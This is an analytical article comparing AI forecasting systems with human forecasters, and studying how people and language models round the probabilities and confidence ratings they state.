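The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests that avoid both the old human baseline and the copying problem. Its paid human forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, during the same season, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten Pros with those of the ten best bots on 99 questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions.

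Metaculus compares the bot team with the Pro team using its own score instead of the Brier score. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, their worst result, and −1.25 in spring 2026. The margin of error in spring was about 3.6 points either way, so either team could have been better. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

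The latest paper, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), reports an even closer result, with a score of −0.26 that is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual Pros were still hard to beat, as nine of the ten outscored every individual bot in spring and four did in summer.

AI systems also compete against the public on Metaculus. In August, they held five of the top ten places in an open summer tournament, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that builds one such system, but a year earlier he had written that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

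### Search, averaging and statistical correction

A model's score without search is the closest available measure of its own judgment. FABench tested eight models with and without search, and the table below shows the results for five of them. Wang and colleagues publish the scores as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so the table converts them back to Brier scores.

| Model | Brier score without search | Brier score with search | Pages read per question |
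|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.6 |

The answer was yes to 62% of the questions, so a forecaster who answered 62% every time would have scored 0.236. Without search, Kimi K3 did no better than this and Claude Opus 5.5 did only moderately better. With search, Kimi K3 did almost as well as Claude. Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of search was closely related to how many pages a model read and unrelated to how accurate it was without search.

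Search helps most when someone has already published the decisive facts. One question was whether South Korea's central bank would keep its interest rate unchanged in July, and the bank raised it. Without search, the models put the chance of no change at 60% to 83%, apparently because the bank had left the rate alone for a long time. With search, they found reports that the bank's committee was split and inflation was rising, and none put the chance above 30%.

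Published opinion can also be wrong. All the models gave Disney's new *Moana* film a 72% to 99% chance of earning more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, but it earned $43.1 million. Some models found pessimistic forecasts but treated them as unlikely extremes. This resembles how people neglected contrary evidence in Koriat and colleagues' experiments, although nearly all the published evidence about *Moana* supported the wrong prediction.

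Many systems also average several forecasts. xAI gave Grok a web search tool and averaged eight forecasts for each ForecastBench question, so its score of 0.102 is for the averaged forecast, not a single answer. In the spring Metaculus contest, the best individual bot scored −4.51 against the Pros and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, though the difference could be due to chance. Adding weaker bots lowered the score, and in the summer contest a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

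For six of the eight models in FABench, averaging a forecast based on saved news with one based on the live web did at least as well as a single forecast using both. The gains were small, and averaging required two runs per question.

Developers can also adjust a system's probabilities after it makes its forecasts, based on how often its earlier forecasts came true. One common method, Platt calibration, fits a simple smooth curve to past results, while isotonic calibration allows any curve that never slopes downward. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) applied both methods to outside forecasts on 4,974 questions and got almost identical Brier scores (0.0757 and 0.0756). Cassi's developers don't make this kind of correction because they find that current models are already broadly well calibrated.

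Simple setups could once compete with the specialized systems. Metaculus runs its own bots, which each give a model some news and the same short prompt. One of these bots won the contest in the first quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, only one finished in the top twenty, and none in the top ten. The software around the model therefore probably accounts for part of the recent progress.

### Too extreme or too cautious?

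On FABench, Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-6 Astra when both could search, but its calibration error was almost twice as large (0.110 compared with 0.058). GPT-6 Astra's error may be mostly noise, because with 287 forecasts in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster of similar accuracy would have an error of roughly 0.05 or 0.06 by chance. Search reduced the calibration error of seven of the eight models. Calibration error measures only the size of the miscalibration, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too extreme or too cautious.

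In an older test on questions from the prediction market Kalshi, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that five models were overconfident, with average confidence between 74% and 82% but accuracy between 65% and 69%. The best calibrated, a Claude model, was at least 90% confident in 20 predictions, but only 14 were right. If its confidence had been justified and the events were independent, a result this bad would happen about once in 2,000 tries.

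*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in forecasts of soccer results. Its calibration curves stayed fairly close to the diagonal. But each curve shows the average forecast of seven model versions, and averaging makes forecasts less extreme, so individual models could be overconfident even though their average is well calibrated.

The soccer forecasts also had useful resolution. For each match, the models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and rated their overall confidence in the forecast. The result given the highest probability came true 49.8% of the time in the lowest-confidence group of forecasts and 73.1% of the time in the highest-confidence group.

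There is less evidence about whether models lean toward "yes", giving events higher probabilities than the outcomes justify. Such a lean would make a model look more overconfident about events it considers likely and less overconfident about events it considers unlikely.

The mix of questions can hide a model's tendency to favor "yes". In an earlier FABench set of 300 market questions, only 22% of the answers were yes, compared with 62% in the main set, so a model with this tendency would be penalized much more on the earlier set. The simplest check is to compare a model's average probability with the share of events that happened, but Wang and colleagues do not report those averages.

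They also don't report how often models gave exactly 0% or 100%. In the Kalshi test, one model gave 90% or more in 104 predictions, about 35% of its total, but that doesn't show how many were exactly 100%. Human forecasters in the Good Judgment Project gave an outcome 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts.

### The public, experts and trained teams

The best AI systems are now closest in accuracy to superforecasters and Metaculus's Pros, and they have probably passed the public. On ForecastBench, the public's Brier score was 0.025 worse than the superforecasters' in 2024, and the best system's was 0.017 worse by January 2026, although the benchmark changed its questions and scoring in between. Most of these systems do research and combine several forecasts, so they most resemble a team of skilled forecasters.

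In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude trailed specialized forecasting systems by about six months. Without search, every model was less accurate than the market price on 54 FABench questions with a matching prediction market. With search but no access to prediction-market sites, the best three models scored slightly better than the market price, but 54 questions are too few to show that they are more accurate.

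The models in the Kalshi test were less well calibrated than tournament forecasters. The published ranges imply that the models were overconfident by 5 to 17 points. Tetlock's political experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, while the Good Judgment Project's groups ranged from 0.7 points for trained teams to 4.3 for untrained individuals. The comparison is rough because these groups all answered different questions. The soccer and FABench results suggest that newer models may be better calibrated, but they do not report overconfidence in the same way.

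The strongest results come from questions that have clear answers and usually settle within months. Alexander's list of forecasts that still need testing includes conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash.

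## Why people report probabilities in round numbers

People who can state any whole percentage from 0 to 100 mostly choose multiples of five or ten. In *Perceptions of Economic Insecurity* (1997), the economists Dominitz and Manski used interviews from 1994 and 1995 with more than two thousand Americans in the labor force. Each person gave the chance that in the coming year they would lose their job, be burgled or have no health insurance. Dominitz and Manski noted that most people rounded to the nearest multiple of five rather than using only 0, 50 and 100.

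The US Health and Retirement Study has followed a far larger group of older Americans since 1992. Every two years, interviewers ask them the chances of events such as living to 75, moving to a nursing home or leaving an inheritance. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence of rounding in the 2006 answers, with some people rounding much more coarsely than others. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) extended the analysis to all seven rounds of interviews from 2002 to 2014.

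In the 2006 survey round, 4% of people used only 0, 50 and 100, another 26% also used other multiples of ten, and 51% gave at least one other multiple of five, such as 15 or 75, but nothing finer. Only 16% gave a number that was not a multiple of five, and three-quarters of them did so only for chances below 5% or above 95%.

Sorting people by their most precise answer makes them look more exact than they usually are. The answers to single questions show more rounding:

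| Answer | Living to 75 | Stock market up in a year | Medical costs over $8,000 next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.9% | 33.5% | 7.9% |
| 0 or 100 | 20.4% | 9.0% | 26.0% |
| 25 or 75 | 8.2% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| 10, 20, 80 or 90 | 27.0% | 18.5% | 32.7% |
| 30, 40, 60 or 70 | 12.0% | 20.2% | 9.2% |
| 5, 15, 85 or 95 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 12.0% |
| 35, 45, 55 or 65 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Not a multiple of five | 1.4% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
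| No answer | 3.8% | 7.7% | 0.9% |

People were more exact near the ends of the scale. Answers to the stock market question suggest that this isn't just because more of their beliefs lay there. People chose 10, 20, 80 or 90 slightly less often than 30, 40, 60 or 70, but they chose 5, 15, 85 or 95 more than twice as often as 35, 45, 55 or 65. Giustinelli and colleagues also classified about 28,000 people by how finely they rounded in each part of the scale. Depending on the topic, 40% to 61% were more exact near the ends than in the middle, and only 3% to 7% were less exact there. Being more exact near the ends is sensible if people care about proportions, because a 2% risk is twice a 1% risk, while 51% and 52% are nearly the same.

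The numbers 25 and 75 were also unusually popular. They made up 8.2% of the answers about living to age 75, compared with 5.2% for the eight other numbers ending in 5 combined. People probably think of 25 and 75 as a quarter and three-quarters.

Individuals' habits were fairly stable. Giustinelli and colleagues put people into seven categories, from those who answered nothing to those who gave the most precise numbers. Of 8,348 people surveyed in both 2002 and 2014, 39% were in the same category both times and 78% were in the same or a neighboring one. Many would match by chance, because most people fall into two large categories. If the two years' categories were unrelated, about 29% would still match exactly and about 69% would be in the same or a neighboring category. The researchers call the stability remarkable, and the 39% and 78% figures probably understate it, because a single unusually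 precise answer can change someone's category.

People with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less. Those over 80 rounded more than those in their fifties.

### When 50 does not mean 50%

Some people answer 50 to express uncertainty rather than to round an estimate. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (1999), Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin examined surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found a suspicious "blip" at 50. They concluded that some people were using the number for the phrase "fifty-fifty", meaning that they had no idea. People who thought aloud while answering often used the phrase that way. The blip vanished when the researchers showed people a scale with the possible answers marked on it.

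Later studies supported this explanation. In *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (2000), Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that answers of 50 were especially common among people who struggled with numbers. In *Measuring risk perceptions* (2012), Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and explain their answers. People who said 50 were more likely than others to explain that they had no idea or that nobody could know. People who gave these explanations also made estimates that were less closely related to their health.

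Other economists have suggested that an answer of 50 is more informative than "no idea", which would tell us almost nothing about the event. On their account, people have a range of probabilities in mind, some more plausible than others, and report whichever of 0, 50 and 100 is closest to the most plausible one. A 50 would then at least mean that the person thinks the probability is somewhere near the middle of the scale.

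In the largest test of a visible scale, *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to type their answers, click on a line running from 0% to 100%, or click on the line and then adjust the answer under a magnifier. Everyone judged the chances of events such as catching the flu. On average, people who typed gave 0, 50 or 100 in 31% of their answers, compared with 5% for people who used either kind of line.

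Most of that drop in 50s came from how the computer recorded the clicks. It stored two decimal places, so a click just beside the middle counted as, say, 49.63. After the researchers rounded the answers to whole numbers, the share of 0s, 50s and 100s was 32% for typed answers, 15% for the plain line and 20% for the magnifier. The share of 50s alone was only 4 or 5 percentage points lower with the lines than with typing. Even this difference may have arisen partly because someone aiming for 50 can easily hit 49 or 51.

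The lines did not make the answers less meaningful. Answers given on a line correlated with people's age, health problems and later flu shots about as strongly as typed answers did, and in a few cases slightly more strongly. Among people who typed, those who were bad with numbers gave 0, 50 or 100 more often than those who were good with numbers, by 8 percentage points after rounding. The plain line nearly removed this difference.

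Researchers can't correct existing data by replacing the extra 50s with any single number. Comparisons in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) suggested that if the people who typed 50 to mean "no idea" had seen a scale, their answers would have been spread over the whole range.

It is also hard to tell which answers of 50 don't match what people believe. A third of the answers about the stock market were 50, which is a reasonable belief about share prices. When interviewers asked about the chance of receiving an inheritance within ten years, only 4% of the answers were 50 and 76% were 0 or 100. Many of those people probably knew whether they had a relative who might leave them something, so 0 or 100 could have been exactly what they believed.

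### Convenience, vague beliefs and lack of effort

Manski and Molinari suggested that people round either to keep communication simple or to show that they have only partial knowledge. Someone who thinks the chance is 63% may report 60% because it is easier to say. Someone else may feel only that the chance is between 50% and 70%, and give 60% as a fair summary without having an exact number in mind. People may also round because they aren't thinking hard about the question.

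Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, analyzed a German survey that asked people directly why they rounded. In July 2024 the participants divided 100% among several possible ranges for the coming year's inflation. Of 2,972 households, 92% used only multiples of five and 71% only multiples of ten. A follow-up question asked for the main reason, and 2,174 households answered:

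- 41% said that the round numbers were what they actually expected.
- 24% wanted to simplify their answer.
- 14% were uncertain about their answer.
- 7% wanted to save time.

The rest mostly said that they did not understand inflation or probability, or would have preferred not to answer.

These replies suggest that people round for convenience rather than because they are uncertain, but they aren't conclusive. A person with a vague belief could honestly say that 60 was what they expected, and people may not know why they chose a number. The format also encouraged rounding, because the probabilities had to add up to 100, which is easier with round numbers.

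Dovern and Glas also compared rounding with how widely people spread their probabilities, a common measure of uncertainty. Households whose best guess for inflation was a multiple of five had a wider spread, with a standard deviation 0.92 percentage points higher than that of similar households. The average standard deviation was 1.64. But households that said they rounded because they were uncertain were no more uncertain on this measure than those that gave other reasons. Earlier research found, by contrast, that professional forecasters who expressed less uncertainty rounded more.

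In a 2014 laboratory experiment by Ruud, Schunk and Winter, greater uncertainty led people to round more. This is the best causal evidence that vague beliefs lead to rounding, but the task did not involve expectations about the future. Uncertainty probably causes some rounding of probabilities too, but the German results show that a round number is not a reliable sign that a particular person is unsure.

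Survey researchers often treat rounding as a sign of little effort, although the evidence is mostly about quantities, not probabilities. According to *Video in Survey Interviews*, more people rounded at least once in live video interviews than in web surveys. In a survey of Indian farmers described in *Does survey mode matter?*, 64% of the harvest figures ended in 0 or 5, compared with the 20% or so expected if all final digits were equally common. Figures ending in 0 were almost as common in person (43%) as by phone (46%), although the researchers had thought that farmers might pay less attention on the phone.

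People probably don't round probabilities mainly to save effort. Few of the German participants said they wanted to save time, though some may have been reluctant to admit it. More importantly, people with a reason to be accurate also round. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project favored multiples of five and ten even though the project scored their forecasts.

### Reading an answer as a range

Rounding can mislead researchers who treat people's answers as exact. Giustinelli and colleagues imagine two people who round their chance of living past 75 to the nearest 25%. If one believes 40% and the other 60%, both will say 50%, and a researcher will see no difference. If they believe 37% and 38%, one will say 25% and the other 50%, and the researcher will see a difference of 25 percentage points when the actual difference is one.

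To avoid these mistakes, Giustinelli and colleagues replace each answer with a range based on how the person answered other questions. Suppose someone answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about money:

1. The researchers separate the answers near the ends of the scale (5 and 85) from those in the middle (30 and 60).
2. The answers near the ends are multiples of five but not of ten, so they infer that the person rounds to the nearest five there. Both middle answers are multiples of ten, so they infer rounding to the nearest ten.
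3. They extend each answer by half a step in both directions. The 5 becomes 2.5 to 7.5, the 85 becomes 82.5 to 87.5, the 30 becomes 25 to 35, and the 60 becomes 55 to 65.

Manski and Molinari's earlier method ignored where on the scale an answer fell. If one person answered 5%, 30% and 85% to different questions, Manski and Molinari would have taken the 5% and 85% as evidence that the person always rounds to the nearest five, and read the 30% as 27.5% to 32.5%. But someone who rounds to the nearest ten in the middle of the scale could answer 30% while believing 34%, which is outside that range.

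Giustinelli and colleagues require at least two precise answers before they treat someone as a precise rounder, because a range that is too narrow may exclude the person's belief. Reading every answer as 0 to 100 would avoid that error but make the answers useless. In the published version of the paper, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) validated their approach with answers from the 2016 interviews.

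Some ranges inferred from a person's usual rounding may still be too narrow. Gouret (*On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, 2016) estimated that most answers of 50 and many other multiples of ten were very coarsely rounded. Someone who usually rounds to the nearest ten may also say 50 to mean "no idea", and the range from 45 to 55 would then be wrong. Inferring a range this way assumes that people have an exact belief, or at least a vague one that fits inside the range. Giustinelli and colleagues suggest that surveys could let people with vague beliefs state a range themselves.

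### What forecasters lose on coarser scales

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project used round numbers less often than the public. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analyzed 888,328 of their forecasts on 380 yes-no questions. Of these forecasts, 49% were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. About a quarter were not multiples of five, compared with fewer than 2% of the older Americans' answers about living to 75.

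Friedman and colleagues wanted to know whether this precision was useful. Many foreign policy analysts avoid exact probabilities because they think the subject is too complex for such precision. They may write only "we assess", which divides judgments into likely and unlikely, or choose between low, moderate and high confidence. Official guidelines for US intelligence analysts list seven levels, from "remote" to "almost certain".

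To imitate these scales, the researchers moved each forecast to the midpoint of its category and calculated the Brier score again. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. The table shows how much worse the scores became, as an average across questions and for the median question:

| Scale | All forecasters, average | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, average | Superforecasters, median |
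|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |
| Three categories | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Seven categories, narrow at the ends | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases in Brier score are so large partly because their original scores were so good. If someone correctly believes that an event has a 2% chance, their expected Brier penalty is 0.0196. If forecasts are rounded into only two categories, the 2% becomes 25% and the expected penalty rises to 0.0725, an increase of 270%. The absolute increase is 0.053, which is serious but less dramatic.

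The last row of the table is the 2015 guideline for US intelligence analysts, which has separate categories for chances within five points of 0 or 100. Superforecasters lost much less accuracy with these categories than with seven equal ones. The equal categories worsened their scores by an average of 86% on forecasts close to 0 or 100, but by only 2% on forecasts around 50. The public's habit of rounding more finely near 0 and 100 therefore keeps detail where it is most useful to the best forecasters.

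Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of categories into which a person's forecasts could be rounded without becoming detectably worse. For superforecasters the average was about 11, or steps of roughly nine percentage points. Rounding to the nearest five points is finer, so it would probably do little harm to most of them. However, these thresholds depend partly on how many questions a person answered, because small losses in accuracy are easier to detect in a long record.

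The researchers expected that people who gave more forecasts between the multiples of ten would lose more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded. They found no clear sign of this after allowing for skill, training and effort. A forecast of 63% rather than 60% is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster can tell the two probabilities apart, though it may look more carefully considered.

### Why rounding costs so little

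Rounding a well-calibrated belief q to p adds (p − q)², the square of the rounding error, to the expected Brier penalty.

Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a number by at most 2.5 points, so it adds at most 0.025² = 0.000625. The average cost is lower because most errors are smaller. If beliefs are spread evenly over the scale and each step has width w, rounding adds an average of w² ÷ 12:

| Scale | Most that rounding can add | Average added |
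|---|---|---|
| Nearest 5% | 0.000625 | 0.0002 |
| Nearest 10% | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| Seven equal categories | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| Three equal categories | 0.0278 | 0.0093 |
| Two equal categories | 0.0625 | 0.0208 |

Using three broad categories therefore worsens scores by about 0.009 on average, more than 40 times as much as rounding to the nearest 5%. Forecasters whose beliefs are mostly near 0% or 100% would see their scores worsen by more than these averages, because the midpoints of broad categories are far from the ends of the scale.

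Overconfidence adds much more to a forecaster's error than ordinary rounding does. Someone who says 90% when they are right 75% of the time adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to their expected squared-error penalty, which is 36 times the most that rounding to the nearest 5% can add.

Rounding and overconfidence are separate faults. A person who rounds to the nearest five will say 80% for any belief from 77.5% to 82.5%. If their beliefs are well calibrated and spread evenly over that range, about 80% of those claims will be true, so their rounded numbers are still well calibrated. They lose only a little resolution, because they no longer distinguish a 78% chance from an 82% chance. Someone who says 93.7% about claims that are true 80% of the time is precise but overconfident.

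The ends of the scale are an exception, because people can round 98% up to 100%, but there are no beliefs above 100% to round down. If beliefs between 97.5% and 100% all become 100%, the average rises by about 1.25 points, which looks like slight overconfidence. This rounding has little effect on the Brier score, but a score based on the logarithm of the probability gives an infinite penalty if an event happens after someone gave it a 0% chance. Saying "fifty-fifty" to mean "no idea" can also add a large penalty. For an event with a 5% chance, saying 50% instead of 5% adds 0.2025 to the expected Brier penalty.

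Very coarse categories can even improve an overconfident person's score. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts into seven equal categories, those near 0 or 100% became slightly more accurate on the median question for forecasters as a whole. The top category turns a forecast of 100% into 93%, which reduces overconfidence as well as precision. Forecasters could get the same benefit by making their most extreme probabilities slightly less extreme, while still distinguishing an 87% chance from a 99% chance.

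## Round numbers in models' stated confidence

Language models also tend to state their confidence in round numbers, most of them high. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The ratings were mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and far fewer answers were right than the ratings implied. Xiong and colleagues suggested that the models might be imitating how people talk about confidence, because human writing shows a similar pattern.

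In one extreme case, GPT-4 was told to solve grade-school math problems step by step and stated 100% confidence in every answer. It got 93.6% of them right, so its expected calibration error was only 0.064, but the ratings had no resolution because they were the same for right and wrong answers.

### A few favorite numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, an updated version of *Rescaling confidence*, Dai and Wang (2026) studied this bunching at round numbers in six newer models. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, 1,319 grade-school math problems, and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

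| Model | Favorite number | Share of ratings | Right when it gave that number | Share of its top three numbers | Multiples of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 96.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 88.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 92.1% |
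| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 95.3% |

The scale has 101 numbers, from 0 to 100, and the models used between 15 and 28 of them. If a model used all 101 equally often, about 21% of its ratings would be multiples of five, because 21 of the numbers are. The actual shares were more than four times as high.

This paper's accuracy figures seem less reliable than its counts of ratings. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the math problems right, although GPT-4 had scored 93.6% on problems from the same set three years earlier. It also reports that Gemini's right answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones 79% of the time, counting ties as half. But so many right and wrong answers were tied at 100 that this figure could have been at most about 62%.

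Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé independently found the same bunching in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They had models sort texts into categories and rate their confidence. Across four sets of texts, the five most common ratings made up an average of 92% of Qwen3-32B's ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

### Scales that make round numbers awkward

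Dai and Wang changed the ends of the scale to test whether models often give 95 because it is a round number or because they really are about 95% confident in many answers. On a scale from 0 to 73, ratings equivalent to 90%, 95% and 100% would be 66, 69 and 73, none of which is a multiple of five. Yet between 71% and 83% of the models' ratings were multiples of five, compared with the 20% expected if they had used all the numbers equally. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was still 58% to 68%.

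From 2% to 6% of ratings were out of range on the scale from 0 to 73, and from 9% to 21% on the scale from 3 to 38, compared with almost none on the usual scale. Dai and Wang counted a rating as out of range only if it missed the range by more than 5% of the scale's width, so a rating of 75 on the scale from 0 to 73 would not have counted.

A scale from 0 to 20 may be the most revealing alternative. It has 21 steps, one for each multiple of five from 0 to 100, so a model that simply rounded its confidence to the nearest 5% could convert 95 to 19 without losing any precision. On the academic questions, GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 41% of its answers when it used the 0-to-100 scale. If those ratings had all become 19, at most 59% of its ratings on the 0-to-20 scale could have been multiples of five, but 61% were. Some ratings must therefore have moved to a rounder number. Probably many did, since GPT-5.2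 also often gave 90, which would have become 18, another number that is not a multiple of five.

Dai and Wang recommend the 0 to 20 scale because it separated right from wrong answers better than the usual scale in every model they tested. GPT-5.2's calibration error also fell from 0.08 to 0.05. However, their main measure of separation splits ratings into high and low at a fixed cut-off, so it can change when many ratings cross that cut-off together. Given the other problems with the paper's accuracy figures, the scale's advantage needs confirming.

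The round numbers don't come from chance in how a model picks its words. Dai and Wang examined the token probabilities of two models as they wrote their ratings, and found that multiples of five held 92% to 94% of the probability among the five most likely tokens. GPT-5.2 still chose multiples of five 88% of the time at a setting that makes its choice of words more random.

The probability that a network assigns to its answer is different from the confidence it states, and it isn't rounded. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of these probabilities were multiples of 5%, as we would expect from computed values with many decimals. Rounding therefore seems to occur when a model has to write its confidence as a number.

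### Precise numbers on the lifespan test

Some models round much less when there is something to calculate. On LifeEval, the test about people's age at death, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the chat models' ratings were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. These averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Multiples of 5% | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
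| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 18.0% | 0.025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 29.0% | 0.031 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chat) | 48.9% | 0.098 |
| GPT-o3 (reasoning) | 69.8% | 0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (reasoning) | 90.1% | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 98.8% | 0.063 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 100% | 0.085 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 100% | 0.267 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave multiples of five slightly less often than the 21% we would expect if it used the scale evenly, so it showed no preference for them.

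This model's unrounded ratings may just be the result of arithmetic, rather than a sign that it had a finer sense of its own uncertainty. A model that remembers roughly how many men die at each age can answer a lifespan question by adding up the chances for the ages within the permitted range, and get, say, 37%. Michael and colleagues told all the models to work step by step on this test, and reasoning models have much more training in doing that.

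Quiz questions involve no such calculation, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro answered them with multiples of five 96.5% of the time. This is only a rough comparison, because the two Gemini models differ in more than the questions they were asked. Better evidence comes from Merdjanovska and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings were bunched whether its reasoning was on or off. Extended reasoning therefore doesn't reliably remove the bunching when a task gives the model nothing to calculate.

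Calibration also depends less on how precisely a model states its confidence than on how well it judges the probability. GPT-o3 rounded almost four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but was nearly as well calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Flash rounded half as often as Claude Sonnet 4 but was worse calibrated.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings could be rounded to the nearest 5% and scored again, as Friedman and colleagues did with the forecasts of tournament volunteers. Worse scores would show that the exact numbers contained information, though it might come from remembered life tables rather than from any insight into how reliable the model's guesses are.

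### How people's ratings differ

Models round about as much as people who answer surveys. Among the six models in the quiz study, 4% to 11% of ratings were not multiples of five, compared with 1% to 7% of older Americans' answers about living to 75, the stock market and medical costs. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project rounded less than either group.

The ratings are distributed very differently, though. The Americans' most common answer about the stock market was 50, and they used the whole scale. For each of the six models, the most common rating was 90 or higher. Much of this difference comes from the task. Survey questions are about events that may be likely or unlikely, whereas a model in these tests rates an answer it has just chosen. Since the models got most of the questions right, many of their ratings should have been high.

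People who took two-answer quizzes are a closer comparison. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1981 study, men claimed complete certainty for 31% of their answers and were right on 84% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was 100% for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. The men claimed certainty less than half as often, even though they had only two options, and their claims were about as unreliable.

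Easy questions don't fully explain models' high confidence ratings. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on questions with ten possible answers, and they got only 16% to 29% of the questions right. All the main models still overstated their confidence, even when the researchers reworded the request to ask for a percentage. The worst cases were questions where the model's token probabilities were spread over several answers but its stated confidence was high.

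Models show little sign of overusing 50 when they rate their confidence in their answers. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that when Qwen3-32B judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, it used only eight confidence ratings: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. It never used 50, the natural rating when two options seem equally likely.

In a different task, a single model did sometimes use 50% to mean "no idea". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models a word and asked for the probability it described. When GPT-5.4 nano, one of the smallest, also had to explain its number, it sometimes put "impossible" at 50%, saying it had no further context. This resembles the survey respondents who type 50 because they have nothing to go on, but the model had misread the question.

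We also can't easily tell whether models, like people, are more exact near 0 and 100, because these models gave so few ratings in the middle of the scale. Their high ratings do fit the human pattern. Qwen3-32B's only unrounded number was 98, and the models often chose 95, which people choose more readily than 55 or 65. Forecasts of real events would be a better test because they often involve low and middling probabilities.

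### Whether "95" works like a phrase

A person who says "I'm 95% sure" may mean only "I'm very sure", and a model's "95%" could be used the same way. Models can match such words to numbers much as people do. Petridis and colleagues compared the numbers models gave for eleven expressions of probability with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

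The models differed most from people on "possible", which they put at about 51 on average, compared with 37 for people. People's answers for that word clustered near 0 and near 50. The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for words such as "unlikely" and "improbable". Since "likely" and "unlikely" are opposites, one would expect their numbers to add up to 100. The models' numbers add up to about 96, and people's to only 85.

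Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model could translate probabilities from numbers into words and back. They gave it a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described that probability. In a separate conversation, they gave it the phrase and asked for a number. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse than that.

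Each model produced only 8 to 23 different numbers across 150 of these round trips. The numbers bunch much as confidence ratings do, but the test would produce some bunching in any judge. If someone calls both 83% and 88% "very likely", the difference between them is lost before the second question. The result shows that models can convert easily between a few phrases and a few numbers, but not that they choose a phrase first when they rate an answer.

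Unusual scales provide a better test of whether "95" is a fixed phrase, because if it is, models should keep giving it when the scale changes. Dai and Wang tried a scale from 60 to 100, on which 60 meant no confidence. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points on the ordinary scale but only about 3 on the new one, clustered near the top. They would have covered about 12 points again if the model had kept using its usual numbers, which all fit on the new scale, and 5 if it had converted them exactly.

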